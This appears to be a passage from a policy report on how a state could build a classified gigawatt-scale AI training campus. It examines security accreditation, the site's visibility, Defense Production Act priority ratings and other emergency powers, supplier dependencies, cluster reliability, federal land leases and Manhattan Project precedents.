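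Finally, an official has to accept the risks of the complete computer system in writing before it can process secrets. Approval usually takes 6 to 18 months, though much of the work can overlap with construction. Livermore handled part of this problem by testing El Capitan on an unclassified network, where HPE and AMD engineers could work on it freely, before moving it to classified work.

No government has built a classified AI campus of this size, so any estimate of how much time the security rules would add is rough. They might add 6 to 12 months if the designers included them from the start and most of the outdoor work stayed unclassified. Converting ordinary halls later would probably take longer, because crews would have to open finished walls and replace installed equipment.

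The Utah Data Center gives some idea of the cost of security. It cost $1.5 billion for 65 megawatts, or about $23 million per megawatt, without computers. Cleanview puts typical American data centers today at $9 million to $11 million per megawatt, and prices have risen since Utah opened. Security accounts for only part of the difference, since the site was also small and had extensive backup systems. If classification added even a quarter to the model site's $9 billion cost for everything except servers and network, the extra cost would be a little over $2 billion.

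Securing a site against the most capable foreign spies might take longer than building it. In a 2024 report on the security of AI models, RAND, an American research organisation, judged that companies could not yet protect a model from a determined effort by a leading cyber power. It expected the necessary technology to take about five years to develop, with help from intelligence agencies. A state could open its site sooner, at some risk of a foreign government stealing the model.

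Private companies already run data centers that the American government has approved for secret and top-secret work. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on about 1.3 gigawatts of computing for government customers, including capacity for classified work, and to start building in 2026. The plan would give agencies more classified computing than any of their own projects, but Amazon would own it and did not promise to put it all in one place.

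### A gigawatt site is hard to hide

Almost anyone could find the site, even if the government classifies what happens inside it, because its machinery is large and has to stand outdoors. Epoch AI's satellite method worked even on Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia.

Satellites can also detect the heat. A gigawatt spread over a campus the size of Abilene's is about 280 watts per square metre, more than the ground there receives from the sun averaged over a year. Landsat, a group of American government satellites, measures surface temperatures in patches about 100 metres across, and anyone can download the images. A government could put the computers underground, but pumps would still have to bring the heat to the surface.

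A site that uses the grid needs high-voltage lines and a large new substation, and the utility has to tell its regulator why it is building them. A gas plant on site needs a pipeline and usually a public air permit. The NSA had a similar disclosure problem in Utah, where the city of Bluffdale supplied its data center's water. In 2014 a local newspaper won an appeal that made the city release the water records.

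Thousands of workers would also know about the site. Contractors have to advertise for electricians and find them somewhere to live, and many workers would post about the job online. During the Second World War the United States built Oak Ridge, which had about 75,000 residents by 1945, to enrich uranium for the atomic bomb. Most of the public knew nothing about the work until the bomb fell on Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union knew through spies inside the project.

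Buying the chips would also leave evidence of the project. American securities rules require Nvidia to disclose any customer that accounts for at least 10% of its revenue, though not necessarily by name. A $20 billion order delivered in a single quarter would be almost a fifth of current quarterly sales. Spreading the deliveries over a year would avoid that disclosure, but staff at Nvidia, TSMC and the server manufacturers would still know about the order.

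A government could make a site less conspicuous by letting people believe it was a company's data center, or by dividing it into ten 100-megawatt campuses. But each campus would need its own grid connection and security plan, and any training run that used all ten would need fast links between them.

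## Emergency powers: what a government can order, take or speed up

A US agency that follows its usual procedures would need three to four years to break ground, and it would wait behind private companies for chips and turbines. The president has legal powers that can shorten many of these waits. The estimates below are rough and assume the site is ready to use whatever arrives early.

| Power | What it speeds up | Usual time | Time with the power |
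|---|---|---|---|
| Priority rating | Accelerators | 16–23 months | 4–11 months |
| Priority rating | Gas plant with large turbines | 5–8 years | About 3.5 years |
| Priority rating | Large transformers | 3–4 years | 1–2 years |
| Exception to tendering | Choosing suppliers | 10–16 months | 1–2 months |
| Emergency environmental procedures | Environmental review | 1–2 years | Weeks to a few months |
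| Compulsory purchase | Getting the land | Months to years | Weeks |
| Emergency power order | Using an old power plant due to close | Not possible | Days, for 90 days at a time |

Funding for new factories and emergency military construction are also available, but they would save little time on a first site.

### The Defense Production Act expires on 11 December

The most useful of these laws is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 after North Korea invaded South Korea. Congress let four of its seven parts expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to cap prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Of the three that remain, Title I covers priority orders, Title III money for industry, and Title VII general provisions, including the act's expiry date.

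The Act is in force today, 5 December 2026, but only until 11 December. Most of it lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November and has extended it twice since, most recently in one sentence of a stopgap spending law, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full. President Trump signed the law on 2 September, after the Senate passed it 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). Like most stopgap laws, it bars new projects, so no agency could use its funds to begin a gigawatt site. The law does protect the contract for a bigger power supply at Los Alamos, which will house the Mission and Vision computers.

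If the Act lapsed again, agencies could not issue new priority ratings or add them to existing contracts. Companies would still have to carry out their existing rated contracts, and agencies could arguably place new orders under them, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a note on the 2025 gap by the law firm Haynes Boone. A government that expected a lapse could therefore sign a broad rated contract with Nvidia beforehand and order racks under it later. The president could also fall back on an older law, the Selective Service Act, which President George H. W. Bush used to keep priority orders going during a lapse that spanned the Gulf War of 1991.

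A House bill would renew the Act until 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), it would let the president use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Now the president need only consider an order necessary for national defense. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April. If the bill passes, a president would probably have to declare an emergency about AI before giving priority to an order for chips.

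### How a priority rating works

An agency with rating authority puts a short rating code and a delivery date on its order. DO is the ordinary rating, and DX, which needs approval from the top of the Defense Department, outranks it. The supplier has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it has to offer the earliest date it can. It then has to fill the order before any unrated work that would delay it, and it may not charge more than for comparable unrated orders. The supplier also puts the rating on its own orders for parts, so the priority passes down the supply chain.

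GAO's *Defense Production Act* counts more than 2.5 million ratings between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, almost a thousand a day, most of them for military equipment. A DO rating would put a data center's orders ahead of private buyers' but behind earlier rated orders. That could matter for small gas turbines derived from jet engines, because they probably compete with military engines for some of the same cast blades.

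In 2007 the Defense Department gave a DX rating to armored trucks that could survive roadside bombs, and monthly output rose more than tenfold by the end of the year. The department had also ordered from several manufacturers at once and had billions of dollars to pay them, so the rating was only part of the reason.

The Act defines national defense broadly, to include energy production, space and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military work. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, notes that the definition even covers renewable energy. A site where the government trained military models would almost certainly qualify.

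Title I also lets the president allocate materials, which means deciding who may have them. To control a material throughout the civilian market, the president has to find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. The federal government used allocation in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country.

### Who waits instead

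A rating adds no factory capacity, so it speeds up one buyer's order only by delaying others. Suppose a factory finishes four large gas turbines a month and has 240 on order, a five-year backlog. The government wants two, enough to generate roughly a gigawatt if the plant also uses their exhaust heat.

Without a priority rating, the government would wait 60 months for its two turbines. With one, it would take the next two produced, and the other 240 would each arrive half a month late. The rating would save the government 2 × 60 = 120 turbine-months of waiting and add 240 × 0.5 = 120 turbine-months to the other buyers' wait. If the government rated ten sites instead of one, the other buyers' turbines would each arrive five months late.

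The real saving is less than 60 months. The next two turbines belong to customers who may have ordered a different model, and a new turbine takes a year or more to make even at the front of the queue. The plant also has to be built around it. If construction takes 42 months, as Newkirk and colleagues assume, a gas plant would still take about that long in total.

Nvidia's queue moves much faster. The model site's order equals about three weeks of Nvidia's sales, so if the company spread the delay evenly, every other customer would get its chips about three weeks late. The rating would save the government about a year, but only if the halls and power were ready.

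The rating may help most with transformers, because a site needs only about five large ones. However, the United States imports most of its large transformers, and a rating binds only domestic factories.

### Money for new factories

Title III lets the president expand supply with loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. In the 1950s this money helped double American aluminium capacity and start a titanium industry.

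The amounts since then have been small compared with the cost of a gigawatt site. GAO counts 222 investments worth about $3.2 billion between 2018 and 2024, averaging $14 million each. The fund can carry only $750 million of uncommitted money from one year to the next. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single shortage normally need an act of Congress, although the president can waive that requirement in a national emergency. The Defense Department has asked for $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, about what the model site would cost, but it wants the money for chemicals, minerals, munitions and other military supplies.

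Presidents also spread Defense Production Act money widely. In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries. Experts doubted that it would lower fuel prices, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Two weeks later, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest payment was for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. President Biden declared transformers essential to national defense in June 2022, but the $500 million Congress provided that year went to heat pumps and minerals.

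Title III could shorten the queue for a second or third site but would do little for the first, because a new chip factory takes four and a half to five years, and even extending a turbine factory usually takes a couple of years.

### Emergency orders to power plants

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order companies to generate, deliver or exchange electricity, or to connect their equipment temporarily. The secretary can do so in wartime, or in an emergency caused by a shortage of power or a sudden rise in demand. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

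After the blackout of August 2003, the US energy secretary ordered operators to switch on a cable under Long Island Sound that had stood idle because of a permit dispute. In May 2025, a week before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the Energy Department ordered it to keep running, and the department has renewed the order repeatedly. The plant can produce about 1.4 gigawatts. Keeping it open cost its owner a net $80 million in about four months, and federal regulators allowed the owner to recover that money from electricity customers across the region. Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups challenged the order in court.

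There are many plants like Campbell. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counted 74 coal plants with a total capacity of 35 gigawatts that were due to retire by the end of 2029. A government could order one to stay open and put a training site beside it, which would save the years needed to build a new plant. The government would still need transformers to connect the two. Relying on a new emergency order every 90 days would also be risky, so the government would want to buy the plant or sign a long contract with its owner.

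These orders can also work against a data center. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department authorised the Texas grid operator to call on backup generators at data centers to protect other customers.

### Construction, tenders and environmental review

When the president declares a national emergency that requires the armed forces, the Defense Secretary can start military construction that Congress has not authorised, using money Congress provided for other military projects. The Trump administration took $3.6 billion from 127 of these projects in 2019 for a wall on the Mexican border. Courts ruled against the transfer, and President Biden stopped the work in 2021. Congress has since capped the power at $500 million per emergency, and $100 million for projects inside the United States. The domestic limit would pay for about 1% of the model site's buildings, power and cooling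 equipment. The emergency power would mainly be useful for early work, such as clearing land, while Congress considered the full budget.

Federal law allows agencies to skip competitive tendering for several reasons. The two most relevant are that only one company can supply what the agency needs, and that the need is so urgent that delay would cause serious harm. An urgent contract normally lasts no more than a year, and an agency cannot use poor planning to justify skipping competition. An agency can also let work start before agreeing the final price, or let it continue during a bid protest if it can justify the urgency. In July 2020 the government ordered 100 million doses of Pfizer's vaccine for $1.95 billion under a type of agreement that most procurement rules do not cover. A similar agreement could save a year on an order for Nvidia racks. It would not provide the money, but Congress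 can approve funding quickly in a crisis. In 2020 it approved $8.3 billion for the pandemic less than two weeks after the president asked.

A government can also speed up environmental review. In April 2025 the Interior Department adopted emergency procedures that cut the longest reviews of energy projects to about 28 days, and the next month it approved a uranium mine in Utah after 11 days. A judge might later find such a review inadequate and stop construction, but the Supreme Court made that less likely in May 2025, when it told judges to defer more to agencies on how much to study.

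States issue most air permits under federal law. The president can exempt a federal agency's site from many clean air rules for a year at a time, but not from the national emission standards for new gas turbines. This exemption could cover a government-owned site, but probably not a private site on rented federal land. The broadest waiver in American law lets the Homeland Security Secretary set aside almost any statute, but only to build border barriers.

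### Land, factories and chips

The government can force landowners to sell if it has legal authority and pays a fair price. Under a 1931 law, it owns the land as soon as it files a declaration in court and deposits its estimate of the value, though disputes over the price can continue for years. In 1942 the Army took about 59,000 acres in Tennessee for Oak Ridge, giving some families two weeks to leave. A gigawatt site would take up about a fiftieth of that area, so the government would rarely need to force a sale, especially as federal agencies already own suitable land.

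Compulsory purchase matters more for pipelines and power lines. New Mexico's land office blocked the gas pipeline for OpenAI's Project Jupiter, but the Supreme Court held in 2021 that companies with a federal certificate for an interstate pipeline can take state land for it. The federal government has weaker powers over the routes of transmission lines, unless an agency such as the Tennessee Valley Authority builds them. Taking land for a line does not speed up the delivery of its transformers.

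Taking a company's chips or data center would be much harder to defend in court. President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not given him that power. The requisition power in the Defense Production Act expired the next year. A part of the Selective Service Act that is still in force lets the president take over a factory that refuses certain orders for the armed forces or for nuclear weapons work, but nobody knows whether a court would apply it to a data center. A president would therefore probably need a new law or the owner's agreement to take over a running campus such as Colossus 2.

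### Suppliers abroad

American ratings have no legal force abroad. Nvidia would have to serve the government first from the chips it received, but TSMC's factories in Taiwan and SK Hynix's in South Korea would not have to give the government priority. This hardly matters for a single site, because Nvidia already has enough chips arriving, but it would matter if the government wanted to increase total output or have its own chip made.

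The law applies to foreign companies' factories in the United States, including TSMC's in Arizona, though the wafers made there still go to Taiwan for packaging. Siemens Energy has a large factory in Charlotte, North Carolina, but its main gas turbine factory is in Berlin.

The Defense Department has agreements with more than a dozen countries under which each side can ask the other to put its defense orders first. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had signed by 2024, but Taiwan and Germany had not. The agreements are not binding, and companies choose whether to take part. Under the agreement with South Korea, Washington could ask Seoul to encourage SK Hynix to move a defense order forward. American officials can also give a priority rating to an ally's defense order with an American company. The British or Dutch government could therefore ask them to prioritize its defense orders with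 Nvidia, but they could refuse.

Persuading companies may work better than compelling them by law. In April 2020 the White House pressed 3M, the American mask maker, to send more masks to the United States and stop some exports. 3M publicly resisted stopping exports, then agreed to import 166.5 million masks over three months, mostly from its factory in China, and kept supplying Canada.

### What the pandemic showed

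The government gave priority ratings to orders for ventilators, masks, test supplies and vaccines. General Motors signed a $489 million rated contract for 30,000 ventilators on 8 April 2020, delivered the first within ten days and finished by the start of September. The company had never made ventilators, but it had started working with Ventec, a small company with a proven design, almost three weeks before the contract.

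Mask production took longer to increase. 3M's American factories made about 22 million N95 masks a month in January 2020 and about 95 million by the end of the year. The government helped pay for the new machines, so the increase cannot be credited to the ratings alone. In both cases the product was already on sale, and the companies could add a production line in weeks or months. Chipmakers can't expand that quickly, and turbine makers are much more like chipmakers than mask makers in this respect.

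Giving vaccine orders priority left some other patients short of medicine. In December 2020, rated vaccine orders took over production slots at Catalent, a contract manufacturer. Horizon Therapeutics had been using those slots to make a drug for thyroid eye disease, which then ran short until the following spring. In early 2021 the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, complained that the priority given to American orders for filters and other supplies was limiting its own output.

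GAO found that agencies had difficulty tracking their rated contracts during the pandemic, and later that some defense suppliers still did not understand how to pass ratings down the supply chain. Many of an AI site's suppliers would have the same problem, since makers of chillers and network switches do little military work.

### The case for and against using these powers for AI

In 2025, the Institute for Progress made the fullest case for using emergency powers. It proposed "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least five gigawatts, where the government would use the Defense Production Act to speed up permits and relieve the turbine shortage. In return, AI companies would have to protect their models against foreign spies. The institute argues that companies underinvest in security because they are racing one another, and that faster access to electricity is the most valuable thing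 the government can offer them. *Civilian Mobilization Under the Defense Production Act* (Tirumala, Vanderbilt University, 2026) describes the Act as one of the government's most powerful and adaptable tools for industry.

The case is stronger for permits than for turbines, although the Act gives the president power over contracts and does not expressly waive environmental law. The institute's proposal for turbines depends on adding manufacturing capacity. If the government only used ratings, it would divert turbines from utilities, and PJM's region is already short of generating capacity.

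In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favored industries. An AI site for the military is closer to the law's original purpose than a refinery is, but a program for all AI data centers would be hard to distinguish from the uses Grabow criticises. In *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, from the Hudson Institute, Schadlow supports the Act but finds that its administration lacks expertise. She thinks the Federal Emergency Management Agency is increasingly the wrong body to coordinate it.

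Customers who lose their place have little recourse against the supplier, because the Act protects companies from claims for damages when they delay other work to fill a rated order. This protection does not expire. Those customers would look for computing elsewhere, which would probably raise the rent for chips already installed, though the government's price would stay about the same. A cloud company that lost a quarter of its expected racks for two or three months could also break promises to its own customers. A single site would cause a few weeks of disruption, which a government could probably justify if it had a pressing military need. The disruption from several sites a year would be much harder to justify.

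### China and France

A 2010 Chinese law lets the state requisition civilian property once it has declared a national mobilisation. It seldom needs such a formal step, because it owns the grid companies, the largest banks and all urban land, and firms generally follow official guidance. In February 2020 China's mask output rose from about 20 million to 116 million a day, and officials directed the output of 3M's Shanghai factory to Chinese hospitals. Beijing could move a state site to the front of Huawei's queue in much the same way. But it could not get memory from CXMT that the company has not yet learned to make in volume, or chips from TSMC.

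France has some of the stronger emergency powers in Europe. Since 2023 its government has been able to order companies to hold stocks of critical supplies and fill military orders before civilian ones. It also requisitioned masks in March 2020. GE Vernova makes large gas turbines at Belfort, in eastern France, and the state owns EDF, so the government could speed up both the turbines and the grid connection. It could not do the same for accelerators, because no French company makes a competitive one. France would have to wait in Nvidia's order queue or ask the US government to give its order a priority rating.

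## The companies a state-run project would still need

A priority rating puts a government's order at the front of the queue, but a company still has to fill it. The table lists the site's eight main inputs, the leading suppliers of each, and the public or state-controlled body that comes closest to replacing them. The last column gives a rough estimate of how long a large, rich state would take to replace the suppliers if it had no such body of its own.

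| Input | Leading suppliers | Nearest public substitute | Time to replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Nvidia, AMD, Google, with TSMC as manufacturer | SMIC (China) | 5–8 years with licensed technology, 20 or more without |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT (China) | About 10 years |
| Lithography | ASML | State-backed toolmakers in Shanghai | 10–20 years for EUV |
| Large gas turbines | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Ansaldo Energia (Italy), Dongfang Electric (China) | 10–15 years |
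| Large transformers | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, HD Hyundai Electric | China XD, BHEL (India) | 3–5 years |
| Grid operation | Private utilities in much of the United States | TVA, EDF, China's State Grid | 2–3 years |
| Construction | Turner, DPR, Rosendin and similar firms | China State Construction | 4–6 years |
| Cluster operation | Large cloud and AI companies | US national laboratories | 2–3 years |

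### Chips, memory and lithography

Public bodies have helped design processors before. RIKEN, a research institute funded by the Japanese government, worked with Fujitsu to develop the processor for its Fugaku supercomputer. The project began in 2014, and the machine opened fully to users in March 2021. The European Union started paying for a processor of its own in December 2018, and SiPearl, the French company designing it, did not send the design to the factory until 2025. Both are general-purpose processors, far too slow to train a large model, and TSMC manufactures both.

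A government that hired experienced engineers could probably design an accelerator in three to five years, but this would replace only the chip designer. The government would still depend on TSMC and the memory firms.

No government owns a company that makes leading high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Of the three companies that make it, only Micron is based in the United States, and much of its production is in Asia.

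A state that buys finished chips doesn't deal with ASML, because TSMC already has the lithography machines. But those machines need ASML's engineers and spare parts to keep working, so a dispute that cut off servicing would probably reduce TSMC's output within months.

After delivery, a buyer still depends on Nvidia to write and fix the drivers and the low-level software inside the chips, and to supply replacement parts. The network also needs optical modules to link racks. Two of the largest makers of these modules, Innolight and Eoptolink, are Chinese, which would be a problem for a classified American site.

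### Turbines and transformers

Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines. The hardest parts to make are the blades nearest the flame, which work in gas hotter than their metal's melting point. Manufacturers cast each blade as a single crystal, with fine internal channels that carry cooling air.

South Korea's Doosan Enerbility began developing a 270-megawatt turbine in 2013, with government support, and had one in commercial operation in 2023. China's state-owned Dongfang Electric took about as long to develop a 50-megawatt model, which also entered commercial service in 2023. Italy's Ansaldo Energia, which a state investment bank controls, took a quicker route and bought the design for its largest turbine from the French company Alstom in 2016.

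A government can also power a site without large turbines. Piston engines, fuel cells, small turbines and solar panels come from different manufacturers, so no single group of firms can block a site's power supply. But China dominates the supply of solar panels and batteries, so some governments that chose solar would still depend on a supplier they would rather avoid.

Transformers are much simpler, and manufacturers understand them well. The bottlenecks are a special magnetic steel, which only one company makes in the United States, and workers who can wind large coils by hand. Hitachi Energy announced a large transformer factory in Virginia in September 2025 and expects it to open in 2028, and a state without experience would need longer. An ordinary order takes three to four years to arrive, so a new state factory would not save time on a first site.

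### Grids and builders

The electricity grid is the input governments can most easily run themselves, and many already do. Where a private company runs the grid, the state can buy the company and keep its staff. Britain announced in April 2022 that it would take over its electricity system operator from National Grid, and the new public body started work in October 2024.

The US government mostly works through private utilities. In February 2026 it lent $26.5 billion to Georgia Power and Alabama Power, which will add more than 16 gigawatts of generation, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future*. The utilities will own the plants.

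Construction is harder because few governments employ builders in large numbers. The US Army Corps of Engineers has more than 35,000 staff, but they mostly design projects and supervise contractors, as they did at the NSA's data center in Utah. China's government owns several of the world's largest construction companies. One of them led construction of a 1,000-bed hospital in Wuhan in about ten days in early 2020, though it was made largely of prefabricated rooms and was much simpler than a data center.

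An American agency has also built on a large scale with its own workers. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in May 1933, and that October the agency began building Norris Dam with crews it had hired directly. It finished the dam in March 1936, after 29 months, the same time Stargate Abilene took to reach a gigawatt. But TVA was hiring during the Depression, when skilled workers badly needed jobs. An agency doing the same now would have to recruit electricians from contractors who are already short of them.

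### The engineers who keep the chips running

A finished site still needs people who can keep one calculation running across tens of thousands of chips. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, it used up to 16,384 H100 GPUs and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware, most often the GPUs.

If chips at the model site failed at the same rate, a run that used all 350,000 GPUs would stop about every nine minutes. After each stop, the run has to go back to the last point at which it saved its progress. Saving often takes time, while saving rarely means repeating more work. In 1974 the computer scientist John Young published a simple approximation for the share of time a job loses if it saves at the best interval:

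share of time lost ≈ √(2 × time to save ÷ time between failures)

If saving takes one minute, this formula implies that Meta's run would lose about 10% of its time and a run on the whole model site nearly half. (The approximation overstates losses this large, and an exact calculation gives about 40%.) Cutting the saving time to five seconds would reduce the loss at the model site to about 14%. These figures exclude restart time.

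Newer hardware may fail less often, and few runs would use every chip. But by this calculation, operators skilled enough to lose 14% instead of 40% on a $29 billion site would gain the equivalent of several billion dollars' worth of extra chips. Engineers keep spare servers ready to replace failed ones, save progress in the memory of neighbouring servers before copying it to disk, and look for chips that keep running but give wrong answers. Meta had automated most of this, and its staff made major repairs by hand only three times in the 54 days. Much of the skill is therefore in software that each company has written for itself.

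Probably no more than a dozen organisations have run a single training job on over 50,000 accelerators. The most likely include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, along with the cloud companies that host them.

Among public bodies, the US national laboratories have come closest to running a machine of this size. Frontier has about 38,000 GPUs and Aurora about 64,000, so the model site would have roughly nine times as many as Frontier and five times as many as Aurora. The laboratories' engineers know how to keep such machines running, though Frontier took almost a year to become reliable after its first record run. A laboratory that hired a few dozen people from the AI companies could perhaps build a good team in two to three years, and much of that time would overlap with construction.

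Hiring engineers for the site would be expensive. Most federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000 a year, and senior AI engineers can earn several times that. The national laboratories can pay more because contractors employ their staff. The government could not order engineers to work there, because the Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts from its priority system. Hiring an AI company to run the site, as at level 3, would be quicker.

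### What Washington gets for its land

The United States currently leaves almost all of this to companies. The federal government is offering land for several gigawatt-scale sites, where private firms pay for and own the buildings.

| Site | Developer | Planned size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio (Energy Department) | SB Energy | 10 GW | Ground broken in March 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky (Energy Department) | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | Developer chosen in July 2026, lease under negotiation in August |
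| Savannah River, South Carolina (Energy Department) | Amentum | 1 GW | Lease talks since July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (Energy Department) | None | Not set | Proposals turned down by August 2026 |
| Fort Bliss, Texas (Army) | Carlyle | 3 GW | Conditional choice in March 2026 |
| Dugway, Utah (Army) | CyrusOne | Not announced | Conditional choice in March 2026 |
| Nine more Army bases | None yet | Not set | Bids due 18 January 2027 |

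Portsmouth is the former uranium plant at Piketon. SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank, will lease the land, build the campus and pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines. It has also agreed to fund a faster clean-up of the old plant, according to a Department of Energy fact sheet (2026). This is the Ohio campus where Nvidia has guaranteed part of OpenAI's rent. OpenAI's lease runs for 20 years, as Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, according to Lilly's *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (2026).

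The government will therefore be the landlord of a campus where private companies own the buildings, supply the chips and decide what runs on them. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) mentions research on fusion, quantum computing and national security only as work the data center "could" support.

The deal at Paducah is similar. Brookfield, an investment firm, will develop and run the campus, and the power company NextEra will own two gigawatts of gas plants and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Any surplus electricity would go to the regional grid. The government also gets a new use for land whose cleanup it expects to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal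 government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). Kentucky's utility regulator still has to approve the power supply agreement.

The developers put the cost of Paducah at more than $100 billion, nearly twice the cost of 1.8 gigawatts at the model site's prices. The power plants and batteries might explain $10 billion of the difference, and newer, more expensive chips probably explain some of the rest. The department expects the campus to be complete in 2031, while Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, gives 2032. Free land, experienced companies and private money have not made the project quick, though some buildings may open earlier.

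The engineering contractor Amentum is negotiating a lease at Savannah River, a former nuclear weapons plant, for a one-gigawatt data center with two gigawatts of on-site generation. Gas would power it at first and new reactors later, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

The Department of Energy asked for proposals at Oak Ridge in October 2025 and received some by the December deadline. By the following August it was declining them to concentrate on Portsmouth and Paducah, as Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. It has not ruled out a data center at Oak Ridge later.

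The Army's first offer, its January notice *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), was mainly about money. It proposed 50-year leases at market value or more, payable in cash or in kind, and required projects to work without Army funding. At Fort Bliss, Carlyle would use most of the computing capacity and the military would have a more secure part of the site, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). This is the clearest case so far of a government trading land for computing, but the Army had not signed a final agreement as of April.

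Fort Bliss also has an ambitious schedule. Army officials want about 100 megawatts of computing by the end of 2027 and three gigawatts by 2029, which is more than the 2.9 gigawatts the local utility can generate for its whole region. They think large gas turbines are the most likely power source, but at current lead times, turbines ordered this year would arrive between 2030 and 2033. In May the local member of Congress wrote to the Army that the power supply was still unsettled and that officials had not finished assessing how to protect the site from attack (Escobar 2026).

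In November the Army instead required companies bidding for land at nine more bases to build a power plant, and it will reject any proposal for a data center alone, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). The plant must restore the base's electricity within an hour of a grid failure and keep it on for at least 14 days. If a company adds a data center, the Army would prefer one secure enough for top-secret work. The leases would last 25 years and could be extended, according to Cook's *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (2026).

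The Air Force, which offered land at five bases in October 2025, has said most plainly that it is not building data centers for itself. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*, private companies will own the sites and use them mainly for commercial work, and the Air Force neither requires nor guarantees any use of its own. It will receive rent and, where a developer builds a power plant, the first right to buy that power if the grid fails.

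All of these deals are at level 2. They bring the government rent, backup electricity, new power lines and clean-up work, but little control over computing. The Energy Department's planned Solstice machine, a large cluster split between Argonne and its private investors, would give researchers a more definite share.

### The Manhattan Project's contractors

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known example of a government quickly creating a large new industry. It spent about $2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or a little over $30 billion in today's money, close to the cost of the model site. The government owned the plants, but companies designed, built and ran most of them.

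| Plant | Builder | Operator | Work started | First operation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-10 pilot reactor, Oak Ridge | DuPont | University of Chicago | February 1943 | November 1943 | 9 months |
| Y-12 uranium plant, Oak Ridge | Stone & Webster | Tennessee Eastman | February 1943 | January 1944 | 11 months |
| K-25 uranium plant, Oak Ridge | J.A. Jones | Union Carbide | June 1943 | January 1945 | 19 months |
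| B Reactor, Hanford, Washington | DuPont | DuPont | March 1943 | September 1944 | 18 months |

DuPont and Union Carbide were chemical companies, Tennessee Eastman was part of the camera company Kodak, and Stone & Webster was an engineering firm. Nobody had yet separated uranium or run a nuclear reactor on an industrial scale. General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, wanted these companies because they knew how to design a large plant, order its parts, train a workforce and keep the plant running.

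At Hanford this experience saved the project a great deal of time. Physicists in Chicago had calculated that the reactor needed about 1,500 tubes of uranium fuel. DuPont's engineers, who were used to leaving a margin for error, insisted on a design with 2,004. When the reactor started in September 1944, it kept shutting down because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing neutrons. The operators solved the problem by loading fuel into the extra tubes. A reactor with only 1,500 might have needed rebuilding.

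DuPont took its Manhattan Project work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, partly because the public had accused it of profiteering from the First World War. The government carried the financial risk and supplied what companies could not buy. Copper was too scarce for the magnets at Y-12, the project's uranium enrichment plant, so the Treasury lent the project more than 13,000 tonnes of silver.

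Contractors still run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, including Oak Ridge. A level 3 site could use the same kind of contract, with an AI company or a university consortium as the operator. The wartime practice of building before the design was finished would also help, since crews could pour foundations before the government knew exactly which chips it would get.

The Manhattan Project's speed is a less useful guide. B Reactor took 18 months from the start of work at Hanford, while xAI took 15 months to reach a gigawatt at Colossus 2. Private builders are already working at a wartime pace, so a government that took over would have little room to speed up construction itself. Hanford also employed about 45,000 construction workers at its peak, roughly six times as many as the model site would need, when the government could control wages and keep key workers out of the army.

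The Manhattan Project's contractors also gave up less than today's companies would. Nobody else was buying enriched uranium or plutonium, so DuPont gave up only the other work its engineers could have done. Nvidia has customers for every rack it makes, at a gross margin above 70%, and the AI companies would be lending the government the people they need to compete with one another. A modern government should therefore expect to pay commercial prices unless it is fighting a major war.

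American factories also made most of the project's equipment. Allis-Chalmers, in Wisconsin, built the magnets and pumps, and Chrysler, in Detroit, made thousands of large diffusers for K-25. Groves could send an officer to any of these factories, but the corresponding factories for AI accelerators are mostly in Taiwan and South Korea.

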